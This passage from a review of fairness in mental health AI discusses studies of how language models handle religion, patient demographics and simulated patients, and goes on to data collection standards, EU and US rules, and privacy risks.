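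*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond to questions about changing religion. In each prompt, a lifelong member of one group felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups included atheists and agnostics, and pairing them gave 182 possible changes (14 × 13) and 3,640 answers across the 20 models.

A language model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also rated 28 of the answers and mostly agreed with it. For each religion, the researchers then calculated:

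directional preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

A positive result means that models encouraged people to join the religion more than to leave it. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism ranked highest, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism ranked lowest. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics.

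Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism were all close to balanced on average, though some models strongly favoured Buddhism and others strongly disfavoured it. These results do not fit the simple idea that models favour large religions over small ones, or secular views over religious ones.

An uneven result may still be fair. Israelsen and colleagues point out that religions differ in how much they demand of members and how open they are to new ones. When a Jewish user considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If that is accurate, giving the same encouragement in both directions would leave out something the user ought to know. The study also used one narrow scenario with no earlier conversation, so its results may not apply to a religious person asking for help with depression.

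### YAQIN and other faith-based tools

After interviewing seven Muslim women and seven mental health experts, Zaraket and Mougenot built YAQIN, a chatbot and guided journal for Muslim women in Britain. Before replying, the chatbot searches a collection of material on Islam and Islamic approaches to psychology and adds relevant passages to its prompt. In their example, a fictional student cannot explain to her therapist how supplication calms her exam anxiety. YAQIN presents supplication as a breathing exercise with recitation, which gives her a way to discuss it in therapy.

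Four Muslim women then tried the prototype and helped revise it, and one mental health expert assessed it. They liked its tone and its use of faith, and asked for more languages and more guidance on daily routines. Zaraket and Mougenot conclude that YAQIN supports "therapy readiness". Feedback from five people is useful for design, but it cannot show whether YAQIN reduces anxiety, brings more women into therapy or handles a crisis safely. Zaraket and Mougenot also warn that AI may misinterpret scripture or give religious guidance without authority.

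Another approach is to change the model itself. Kadous and colleagues describe a companion experiment that trained a version of Google's Gemma on faith-based advice. When the model had no information about the user's faith, the share of Wingate's questions that it answered with meaningful religious content rose from 1% to 30%. That helps believers who do not mention their faith, but an atheist asking the same question would presumably also get more religious content.

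### The case for a secular default

A therapist or chatbot has good reasons to begin without religion. A public service has to treat people of every faith and none, and 39% of the London patients had no religion. Someone who has left a strict religious community may not want a chatbot to recommend prayer. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that too much religion could feel like proselytising, and Kadous and colleagues accept that secular counselling norms are defensible, and often best practice, in a secular setting.

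Religion can also be part of the illness. Cambridgeshire Insight gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder with religious compulsions. FaithfulBench criticises models for treating guilt as a symptom to relieve when a tradition sees it as a call to repent. But treating guilt as a symptom may be right for a patient who repeats the same prayer for hours because it never feels sincere enough.

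Even when a model is given the user's religion, that may not be enough to determine which advice fits. When Kadous and colleagues compared seven Protestant traditions on 50 everyday questions, the traditions disagreed in substance on 16%. The researchers left those questions out of the benchmark.

The London results offer some support for secular therapy as well. Christians recovered as often as people with no religion, and so did patients of other faiths taken together. If secular therapy failed believers in general, those groups should have done worse too. Muslim patients' lower recovery rate probably has more specific causes, such as discrimination, displacement, poverty or therapists' unfamiliarity with Islam. The comparison is limited because the data include only patients' stated religion, and many of the Christians may not have been devout.

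A therapist or chatbot that is secular by default can still bring up religion. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, which is close to what the people Islam interviewed wanted from their therapists. The question is worth asking even when a patient's religion is on file, because an entry of "Muslim" does not show whether the patient wants to talk about prayer in therapy.

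## Do language models have the same gaps, and can simulated patients fill them?

Researchers can count the women, or the patients with no recorded ethnicity, in the hospital records used to build a suicide risk model. They can rarely do this with large language models, because most developers do not disclose the training text. Researchers instead have to change what a prompt says about a person and see whether the answer changes, as in the tests of religious advice.

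Disclosure might not solve the problem, because people seldom state their race when they write about their troubles. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tag mentions of gender, race, age and income in 3,626 social media posts about stress and wellbeing. There were about 2,000 tags for gender but only 13 for White people, 11 for Hispanic people and four each for Black and American Indian people. Some of these tags do not describe the writer. One post, in which a Black person wishes to trade bodies with a "white boy", has a tag for each race.

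The researchers needed three posts to accompany each question they gave the tested models. When they had fewer, they used Claude to write the rest, so part of their bias test relied on a language model's portrayal of the groups in question.

### What matched prompts can show

In a matched test, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the person's identity, for example from "White" to "Black". One pair proves little, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But if the answers differ consistently over many pairs, the change of identity must be the cause. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, point out that nobody can run this test on human patients, and that it cannot show why a model reacts to the change. A difference in answers therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap in the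 training text. The model may have seen too little text about a group, or plenty of text full of stereotypes, and later training meant to make it considerate could also have an effect.

Results also depend on how the prompt conveys identity. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) compared explicit gender terms with male and female names in prompts to GPT-4o and found that the size and direction of the bias changed. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of chatbot advice on eating disorders, cites similar evidence for names and group labels in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit outside mental health, tests stated identity and names separately.

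Matched prompts also miss differences in how people write. In Rai and colleagues' study of Facebook users, signs of depression appeared in White participants' language but hardly at all in Black participants'. A test that changes only one word cannot detect a model that misreads how a group expresses distress.

Models should sometimes give different answers to people from different groups. For example, a suicidal transgender teenager may be better served by a helpline for transgender people than by a general one.

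### MENTAT

The most careful set of questions for such tests is MENTAT, which Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) describe in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*. US psychiatric clinicians wrote its 203 multiple-choice questions without help from language models. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, monitoring a patient's progress, triage (how urgently someone needs care) and documentation. The team replaced demographic details that should not affect the answer with variables, so the same patient could be a man, a woman or non-binary, and of any of several ethnicities.

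The researchers put 183 of the questions to 22 models, including versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They left one model out of the averages because it did little better than guessing. On average, the other 21 were more accurate for men than for women by 10 percentage points in monitoring and documentation and by 8 in triage. In diagnosis, accuracy was almost the same for women (85%) and men (84%) but lower for non-binary patients (81%).

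The results for ethnicity have no such pattern.

| Patient described as | Accuracy, diagnosis | Accuracy, monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 89% | 70% |
| Black | 86% | 78% |
| Native American | 86% | 73% |
| White | 84% | 75% |
| Asian | 87% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 87% | 63% |

Diagnostic accuracy was lowest for White patients, 5 points below that for patients described as African American. In treatment, accuracy was 7 to 11 points higher for Native American patients than for African American, Asian or Hispanic patients. If scarce training data were the main cause of these gaps, accuracy would probably not be higher for Native American patients.

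In the United States, "Black" and "African American" largely describe the same people, yet the first two rows of the table show an 8-point difference in monitoring accuracy between them. A shortage of data about the group cannot easily explain that difference. The choice of term itself seems to affect the models' accuracy, so some of the other differences in the table may be equally arbitrary.

The gender gap is more consistent, but it is based on few questions. If the 183 questions have the same mix of tasks as the full set, about 44 are on monitoring and 25 on triage. A 10-point gap in monitoring would then amount to four or five questions, and an 8-point gap in triage to two. The published margins of error in monitoring are only 2 or 3 points, but they may be too narrow because they come from averaging the results of models that all answered the same questions.

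The gap on monitoring questions is the most worrying of the three because those questions have only one correct answer. Triage and documentation questions are deliberately ambiguous, and the clinicians disagreed about them, so a model that changes its answer when the patient is a woman may have moved to another option that some psychiatrists would defend.

None of the models dates from 2026. MENTAT could show whether the gap persists in current models, but these results describe an older generation.

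### Newer tests

McCalla and colleagues tested ten configurations from five model families on 1,152 short descriptions of a patient with a possible eating disorder. Half were clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of these, whatever the patient's gender, race, age, income, level of English or place of residence.

The other half were ambiguous. In these, the odds of a major depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms, and more than nine times as high for Latino patients. Asian patients had nearly three times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis.

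These are odds ratios, so a ratio of six does not mean that a diagnosis is six times as likely. If a model diagnosed depression in 50% of White patients, six times the odds would mean diagnosing it in about 86% of Black patients. That is still a very large difference between patients who are identical apart from the description at the top of the page.

Clinicians tend to overlook anorexia in men, but when the models made the diagnosis, women had less than half the odds of an anorexia diagnosis that men had. The models were evidently not just copying clinicians' habits. The study cannot show which group received worse diagnoses, because ambiguous cases have no agreed diagnosis. Its results do show that a developer who tests only textbook cases could find no bias.

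Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the test with the newest model, in *CompAIssionate Other*. They added one sentence, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight", to the start of each of 1,154 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 about distress without suicidal content. The sentences covered nine marginalised identities, four majority ones, and two neutral statements ("student" and "teacher") to check whether any personal detail would change the reply. They tested two commercial models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and four that anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-mini and a medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B.

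The writer's identity made little difference on basic safety measures. Each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis contacts at almost the same rate for marginalised and majority writers, and none refused to engage with marginalised writers more often than with majority writers. The choice of model mattered far more. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, while Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in at least 96%.

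Identity did affect how the models explained the person's distress. One writer was worried about surgery, rent and a relationship. The reply to the "I'm White" version mentioned financial worries, while the reply to the "I'm an immigrant" version instead mentioned immigration status, which the post had not raised. On the two sets of suicide and self-harm posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% and 8.7% of replies, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. The rate was highest for immigrants, at up to 34% of Gemini's replies, and did not exceed 1.6% for Muslims in any model.

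An unsupported explanation may still be true, and Goel and colleagues did not ask users how they felt about the replies. But a person in crisis may well stop talking to a chatbot if they have to correct its account of their life.

The problem was also fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers gave the models instructions written with a clinician, unsupported explanations fell to under 1% of replies for marginalised identities. But the models then engaged less with identity in general, including where it might have helped.

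Newer models therefore still have some of these problems. Gemini-3.8-Flash was the best of the six at recognising suicide risk, but it was also one of the two most prone to blaming identity. The tests measured different things, though, and Goel and colleagues used mostly small or cheap models. Neither study shows whether MENTAT's gender gap persists, or how the largest models of late 2026 would perform.

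### Who uses chatbots for mental health?

These errors matter more if the people affected rely on chatbots. KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among White adults.

The reason may be age or lack of insurance rather than race. Adults under 30 (28%) and people without health insurance (30%) were the most likely to use AI for mental health, and Hispanic adults are more likely than others to be uninsured. About one in five people who used AI for any kind of health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Similarly, *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, 2026) reports that Black Americans turn to AI because of gaps in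 access to care, even though they fear racial bias in the technology.

Only 42% of those who used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. The rest may have had nobody to notice if the AI gave a poor answer.

Asian Americans are easy to overlook here. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 56% of Asian adults used chatbots for health in general, compared with 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of White adults. Pew also asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for social and mental health support, and Asian adults were the only group more positive than negative about any of these uses. But both results cover only Asian Americans who speak English, so they leave out some of the people for whom language is the greatest barrier to therapy.

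### An early attempt to generate the missing accounts

When data on a group are scarce, a developer can ask a language model to write as many fictional patients as the project needs, as stories, conversations or questionnaire answers. These simulated patients cost little to produce and put nobody's privacy at risk.

In *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) examined whether such accounts resemble real ones. They asked GPT-3 to write as a depressed man or woman of a stated race and describe the main source of stress in their life. They compared the resulting 3,120 posts, 780 for each of four racial groups, with 2,607 survey answers from patients diagnosed with depression and psychosis.

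Many of the topics matched. Health and relationships were more prominent among women in both sets, and school was more prominent among Asian writers. But the similarity score, which compared the typical words for each topic, would have been 0.75 even for two random sets of words. Money matched well, at 0.94, while family scored only 0.78.

The generated posts also clearly differed from the real survey answers. Women wrote about money more than men did in the survey, but less in the generated posts. Racism and police violence were prominent in the posts GPT-3 wrote as African Americans, but did not emerge as a topic in the survey. Other research links hostile police encounters to depression, so GPT-3's posts may reflect a real pattern that this survey missed. The generated posts also never mentioned suicide or self-harm, though real accounts of depression often do.

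The real survey had only 221 answers from Black participants. GPT-3 could produce 780 posts, but the researchers had far less real material to check them against. Mori and colleagues advise against using their dataset to supplement human data, because doing so could reinforce biases. They offer it for studying the assumptions about each group in models' output.

### Keough's audit

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. Keough chose four low-cost models of the kind a company might use to generate simulated patients in bulk: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. Keough combined five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 demographic groups.

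Each model answered for each group 30 times from a clinician's description and 30 times from a first-person one, for 28,800 responses in all. The models were prompted to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were in that group. The main measure was the PHQ-8.

Keough compared the results with NHANES, a US national health survey that uses the same questions. The table covers only simulated patients who were not transgender, because NHANES does not identify transgender people.

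| Group | Average in survey | Average in simulation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Black | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Hispanic | 3.2 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Asian | 2.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Women | 3.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Men | 2.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Low income | 4.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle income | 3.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| High income | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Every group of simulated patients scored too high for depression, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. About 18% of the simulated patients scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of the 14,400 responses in this comparison reached 20, while about one in 170 real adults does. Training a screening tool on these patients would give it too many examples of moderate depression and none of severe depression.

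The models also failed to reproduce two of the three racial differences that Keough tested. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher than White adults. In the simulation, both differences were close to zero, and two models reversed the gap between Black and White adults. The models did reproduce the lower average among Asian adults, but somewhat exaggerated it.

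Differences this small would not matter for one patient. But a researcher who used simulated patients to look for racial disparities would find hardly any between Black, Hispanic and White people, and could wrongly conclude that none exist.

Individual patients looked plausible. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients who scored 10 or more had at least one of these at the required level. About 90% would have passed if the models had assigned symptoms at random, in the proportions they generally used. Most of the models therefore did better than chance at combining symptoms that belong together in depression, but GLM-4.7 did not. Keough tested the cases against only this one rule and did not ask clinicians to review them. Still, someone who reads a few such plausible patients could approve a dataset that is badly wrong as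 a whole.

Subtracting about 4 points from everyone's score would not correct the excess, because it varies with income, and the relationships between symptoms also changed with income and gender identity. Even a separate correction for each characteristic was off by about 0.4 points for some combinations.

Keough also found that two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. Simulating a varied group of patients requires responses to differ, but this much variation makes a single response unreliable as a patient's score.

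### The patients nobody can check

The simulated transgender women averaged 10.1 points and the transgender men 9.9, around 3 points more than other women and men. All four models gave transgender patients higher scores, but the difference ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash.

Keough could not determine which model was closest because no usable national benchmark exists. In 2022 another federal survey gave the PHQ-8 to 27,651 adults and also asked about gender identity, but the government has not released a file with both sets of answers. The government dropped the gender identity questions in 2025. Smaller studies of transgender people recruit mainly through clinics and advocacy networks, where distress may be more common. Keough's design also included no non-binary patients.

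### How far to trust the audit

The choice of comparison data may explain some of the inflation. NHANES interviewers asked the questions aloud for most of the period, and people admit to less when someone is listening. Depression has also become more common. The excess is about a point smaller when the comparison is the 2021–2023 survey, which people answered on a computer, but it remains in every group. The prompt also described a screening visit, and people seen in clinics score higher than the general public. Only about half of the overall excess remains when the comparison is with primary care patients.

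The figure of 5.5 for people on low incomes is the least reliable, because the prompts for this group also mentioned Medicaid, and people enrolled in it are more depressed than others with similar incomes. With a benchmark that matches the prompts, the excess falls to 4.2.

The prompts also stated each person's race and gender identity outright, so the results may not apply where a model has to infer them from a story. All four models were cheap and dated from early 2026 or before. A more capable model might do better, but the audit can't show whether it would. These limits affect the size of the inflation more than the loss of the racial gaps, because a bias in the survey that raised or lowered every group equally would cancel out when groups are compared.

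### Patients who are too alike

Simulated patients are also too alike, and stronger models do not remove this problem. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared real answers to eight questionnaires with those of 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among simulated and real people with the same PHQ-9 total, between 15 and 24, the answers of two patients simulated by the same model were 3.0 to 8.6 times more alike than those of two real people.

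Real people reach such totals through different combinations of symptoms. One sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate. Only about half of the real people (47% to 62%) reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with at least 99% of simulated patients. In effect, each model rated every symptom at the level that seemed typical for the stated severity. Models told to simulate mild depression had a median score of 12, in the moderate range.

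The paper also explains why asking for more patients does not produce more variety:

variety in the answers ≤ variety in the descriptions + randomness in each answer

Prompts that name only four levels of severity carry very little information, and the models gave nearly the same answers each time they were given the same description. More randomness would make the simulated patients differ from one another, but not in the ways real people do. Longer descriptions from published simulators helped but did not close the gap.

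The same limit applies to demographic groups, although *The Average Patient* did not compare them. Adding "Somali refugee" to a prompt can change the answers only through what the model already associates with those words.

### Why generating more patients cannot fill a gap

The average score in a simulated group has two kinds of error:

simulated average = true average + the model's error + random error

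Generating more simulated patients reduces random error but doesn't correct the model's own error. Suppose a model overestimates a group's depression scores by 4 points. The average of 100,000 simulated patients will be very precise but still 4 points too high. The average of a random sample of 20 real people, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

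A developer who knew the size of a model's error could subtract it, but the only way to learn its size is to measure real members of the group. For transgender Americans, the four models in Keough's audit produce four different estimates, and a larger simulation would make each estimate more precise without correcting its error.

Simulated patients also cannot supply labels missing from a dataset, such as which patients in a hospital's records are refugees, or reveal distress that a questionnaire did not cover.

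### Where simulation can help

Simulated patients are more useful when the facts come from real people and the model supplies only the words. *The Average Patient* gave models the symptom profiles of real respondents to express in interviews, which restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation. These simulated patients also provided a fairer test of an AI system that assesses patients. The system placed about half of them in the right severity band, compared with about a quarter of the patients defined only by severity.

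Simulated patients are also promising for training counsellors. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients changed their measured skill. Simulated patients still need checking against real ones, and other language models may be poor judges of them. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites research in which experts' realism ratings moved in the opposite direction to a language model's.

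Fictional cases are also good enough for testing a model's consistency. McCalla and colleagues drafted their patients with help from ChatGPT and Claude, but this does little harm to the comparison because they were asking whether the diagnosis changed with the patient's identity, not how common anorexia is.

There are no real profiles for a group that nobody has measured. A developer could take the symptoms of a typical NHANES participant and have a model write them into the story of a newly arrived refugee. The story might be moving and believable, but the symptoms would still be those of someone from the general American population.

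## What data should be collected, and what are the risks of collecting it?

Filling a representation gap means asking real people about themselves and recruiting more people from underrepresented groups, because researchers can't simulate a group that nobody has measured. One risk is that a data field for refugee status, which helps a researcher check whether a model fails refugees, could also help an official compile a list of them.

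### Asking everyone

The most direct remedy is a mandatory field, which prevents staff from closing a patient's record until they have asked about religion, for example. The patient can still answer "prefer not to say". *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends that people describe themselves wherever possible. If staff or software assigned the labels instead, whoever publishes the data should explain how and why.

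Some evidence suggests that making it mandatory to record religion produces more complete data. The London therapy services that required it had religion recorded for 93.4% of patients, compared with 40% to 55% in two earlier studies. The comparison is loose because the studies covered different services and years. The share of patients with an informative answer also matters more than the share with a completed field.

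Another proposal is to record finer categories and merge them only for analysis, since nobody can split a broad label afterwards. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loss of detail when a form records age in ten-year bands or accepts only "male" or "female".

More detailed data on existing patients did help in London. Nationality records from two services there suggested where many of the White Muslims with low recovery rates came from.

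### Finding more people from small groups

If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about 100 of its members. Researchers can instead over-sample the group, for example by recruiting 500 people from it and 500 from everyone else. To estimate an overall figure, they then give each person a weight *w* that restores the true proportions. Weighting costs some precision, and a standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

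effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

Here the weights are 0.2 for the small group and 1.8 for everyone else.

| | Random sample | Over-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the small group | 100 | 500 |
| Margin of error for the group, if the true figure is 40% | ±10 points | ±4 points |
| Effective sample size for the overall figure | 1,000 | about 610 |

The Amsterdam survey that tested the PHQ-9 in six ethnic groups shows that over-sampling can work on a large scale. The researchers sampled each group separately and recruited more than 2,000 people from each. But most people they invited did not take part, and over-sampling cannot correct for differences between people who accept and people who refuse.

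Community organisations might reach some of the people who refuse. MindTech, a mental health technology research centre in Nottingham, describes a review of 57 remote or online trials. Fewer than half reported participants' ethnicity, and under 2% reported disability. MindTech argues that researchers should involve seldom-heard groups from the start, but gives no figures on whether this changes who takes part.

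MindTech also reports that 85% of participants in the UK samples were White and presents this as under-representation of ethnic minorities. About 82% of people in England and Wales were White in the 2021 census, so the shortfall is small, at least in the trials that reported ethnicity. The review found that men, people without jobs and people with less education were also often missing.

Recruiting through community groups, such as mosques or refugee charities, can reach people who avoid clinics. It can also introduce its own bias, because it will mostly reach people who already use those groups.

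Pooling data from several sites is often cheaper. If ten clinics each have 10 cases from a group and combine their data, the margin of error for a sensitivity estimate of 40% falls from about 30 percentage points to about 10. Pooling gave the American suicide studies enough Hispanic and Asian patients to test their models on, but even seven health systems together had too few suicides among American Indian and Alaska Native patients for a reliable test. Pooling can also lose detail, because sites that record ethnicity differently have to agree on categories they can all fill.

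### STANDING Together

Alderman and colleagues' advice on self-description is part of STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health datasets. The project initially focused on race and ethnicity, but its organisers broadened it when they found that the relevant characteristics overlap and vary between countries.

The team first reviewed existing standards, screening 10,646 records and keeping 30. It then ran a Delphi study, in which people vote on draft recommendations, comment on them and vote again on revised versions. The first online round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and a third, on one late addition, had 71. No recommendation was removed in these rounds, which is unsurprising because removal required 75% of voters to reject it.

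At a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, 26 people voted in person on the recommendations, each of which needed 70% support to be kept. They removed three and added one. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project, but it ran mostly online and in English, which Alderman and colleagues acknowledge will have excluded some people.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who build datasets. They ask them to:

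- list the groups in the data and any expected groups that are missing, with reasons
- report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- describe how missing data differ between groups
- explain who assigned labels such as diagnoses, and which labels are likely to be biased
- point out groups at risk of worse health, such as refugees or a marginalised religious community.

The other 11 are for developers who use the data. Before testing a model, they should name the groups it might fail. They should then report its performance in each group, with margins of error, and look for failures in groups they did not name. If they find a risk, they should publish a plan to manage it.

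Under the recommendations, the Eindhoven suicide-risk team, whose ethnicity data had too many blank entries to use, would have to report how many were blank and, if possible, why. That would help a hospital decide whether to trust the model, but the data would still be missing. The recommendations also set no minimum number of people from any group. A team that cannot meet a recommendation can explain why instead, which is realistic for small projects but lets a developer describe a serious gap and release the model anyway.

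Otokiti and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which funders would pay for AI studies only if the researchers report demographics in a standard way and meet minimum thresholds for representativeness. But a threshold based on population share would still leave too few people from a small minority for testing.

### Do people document their datasets?

STANDING Together had some official recognition by late 2025. In *Data Fit for Health Equity*, Laws and Cockburn (2025) list acknowledgements from the British and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council. But they also report a lack of tools for putting the recommendations into practice and warn that full adoption could be expensive. Laws raises these concerns having helped write the recommendations.

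No one has counted how many datasets follow STANDING Together, but Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, looked for five older kinds of documentation. The best known is the datasheet, a list of 56 questions about why and how a dataset was made. The team found 260 completed documents across the five kinds, and only 18 described health data. They also analysed 1,332 papers that cited the original datasheet article and found that 64 contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

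These searches ran in 2024, before the final STANDING Together recommendations came out, and could not find documents that companies kept private. Still, they show that researchers can easily praise documentation without producing any. Heinke and colleagues' own project needed more than 15 people and two months to complete one form. Even the form designed for health data covered only 29 of the 51 pieces of information they identified in the STANDING Together recommendations.

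Neither study shows that documentation led anyone to recruit different people. Documentation helps immediately by revealing gaps, but someone else then has to act on them.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, sexual orientation and health, but not sex, nationality or country of birth. The exceptions, which come with conditions, include explicit consent, health care and scientific research. A hospital that has a lawful reason to record a patient's religion for their care cannot automatically pass it to a company that wants to test software. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

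The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception that let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen the exception and require only that the use be "necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, asking for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope.

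*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restored the strict test but extended the exception to developers and users of all AI systems and models. The developer of a wellbeing chatbot can therefore qualify even if the chatbot does not count as high-risk.

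The exception, now in Article 4a, applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. Developers must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, keep them secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

Requiring developers to delete ethnicity data protects patients but makes later checks harder. Alderman and colleagues recommend repeated testing because a model's performance can change over time. A developer who has deleted the data will need to obtain them again after each major update.

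Article 4a also permits the use of data without requiring anyone to collect them, so it does not help a developer whose source hospital never asked about religion. The AI Act's own data rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start date for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which generally include medical devices.

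### American policy

In March 2024 the White House budget office revised the US federal standard for data on race and ethnicity. It merged two questions into one, added a Middle Eastern or North African category and made more detailed subgroups the default. Federal agencies had until 2029 to comply. Under the new standard, an Iranian patient who had no obvious box to tick on an older hospital form would have one.

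A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to list only "male" and "female" on forms that require a person's sex, and not to ask about gender identity. National surveys then dropped the questions that researchers would have needed to check simulated transgender patients against real ones.

The US National Institutes of Health has required the clinical research it funds to include women and minorities since 1994. A 2022 law required companies to submit diversity plans for many late-stage drug trials and some device studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took its draft guidance on these plans offline in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order. Removing the guidance did not repeal the law, but it gave companies reason to doubt how firmly the agency would enforce it.

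AI developers faced weaker requirements to begin with. Arora and colleagues explain that the FDA asked for any available demographic information about the data used for medical AI, but set no minimum representation for any group.

### Surveillance and leaks

The most serious objection to collecting this data is that the people who would benefit most from being represented in it are often those most at risk if they are identified. Patients may tell a therapist about their faith, sexuality or how they migrated, believing that only the clinic will know. The transfer of Medicaid data to immigration officers shows that a government can later use health data for a purpose patients never agreed to. Alderman and colleagues warn that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution.

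Patients can still be identified after their names are removed, particularly when the categories are detailed. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 patients uses 20 ethnic categories, ten religions, 50 countries of birth, ten age bands and three gender options. That allows 300,000 combinations, or 30 for every patient. Many patients will share the common combinations, but there may be only one Christian man in his sixties who was born in Somalia, and anyone who knows him could find his diagnosis in the data.

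Supporters of data collection reply that researchers can publish group totals instead of individual entries, and STANDING Together recommends this when individual data could endanger people. Clinics can also ask less dangerous questions, such as whether a patient needs an interpreter and what year they arrived. Both affect the patient's care and a model's accuracy, and neither reveals whether the patient is in the country legally. But if clinics don't record legal status, nobody can check how well a model works for asylum seekers in particular.

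Promises about future use are the weakest safeguard, since a new government can change the rules after the patient has answered. There is a strong case for not asking about legal status unless the clinic needs the answer for the patient's care. Not asking about religion also has risks, because the gap in Muslim patients' recovery in the London results would have been much harder to see without that data.

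### Fixed labels and unequal burdens

Another objection is that forms record complicated and changing identities as permanent facts. A patient who identifies as Kurdish may be recorded as "White other", and one who leaves a religion may still have it on file 20 years later. Researchers may then treat the label as the cause of illness. Alderman and colleagues note that poverty, discrimination or violence often explains a link between race and disease better than race does.

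They nevertheless recommend recording such characteristics, because nobody can check for unequal performance without them. They also cite research in which algorithms inferred race without being trained to. A model may therefore still infer a patient's race when the field is left blank, even though the people auditing the model can't see it. Letting patients give several answers, correct them and see how the service has recorded them would reduce the harm, though no form can remove it.

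Over-sampling also means that members of the small group answer more of the questions and take more of the privacy risk. In the over-sampling example, each of them is nine times as likely to be recruited as anyone else. Yet Laws and Cockburn expect better reporting to benefit patients only in the medium to long term. Some participants will have finished treatment by then, and others may never be able to afford the resulting product.

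Researchers can pay participants, tell them what the study found and ask only questions that someone has a plan to analyse. STANDING Together paid the members of its patient committee for attending the Birmingham meeting but offered nothing to the people who voted online. Some people value taking part. Fatou, a participant, told MindTech that involving a Black woman like herself brings more cultural awareness to research and would lead to better outcomes. That is a good reason to invite people to take part, though researchers are still not entitled to their time.

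### "Disordering Datasets"

Better demographic data may also distract from a deeper problem. Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022), in *Disordering Datasets*, studied a community of researchers who compete to detect mental illness in text. They examined three of its datasets, along with papers, interviews and talks by its members. One had more than 10,000 essays by schoolchildren, used to predict their psychological health decades later. Another had 1.5 million Reddit posts, used to estimate suicide risk, and the third had tweets from 600 people, used to distinguish depression from PTSD.

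Many of the researchers had personal reasons for wanting to help people with mental illness, but Mathur and colleagues argue that the research centred on finding patterns of disorder in personal writing. They say this focus leaves out much of the social side of mental illness and can turn people's experience into pathology. A contest rewards the model that best reproduces the labels, whether or not the labels capture what is wrong in someone's life.

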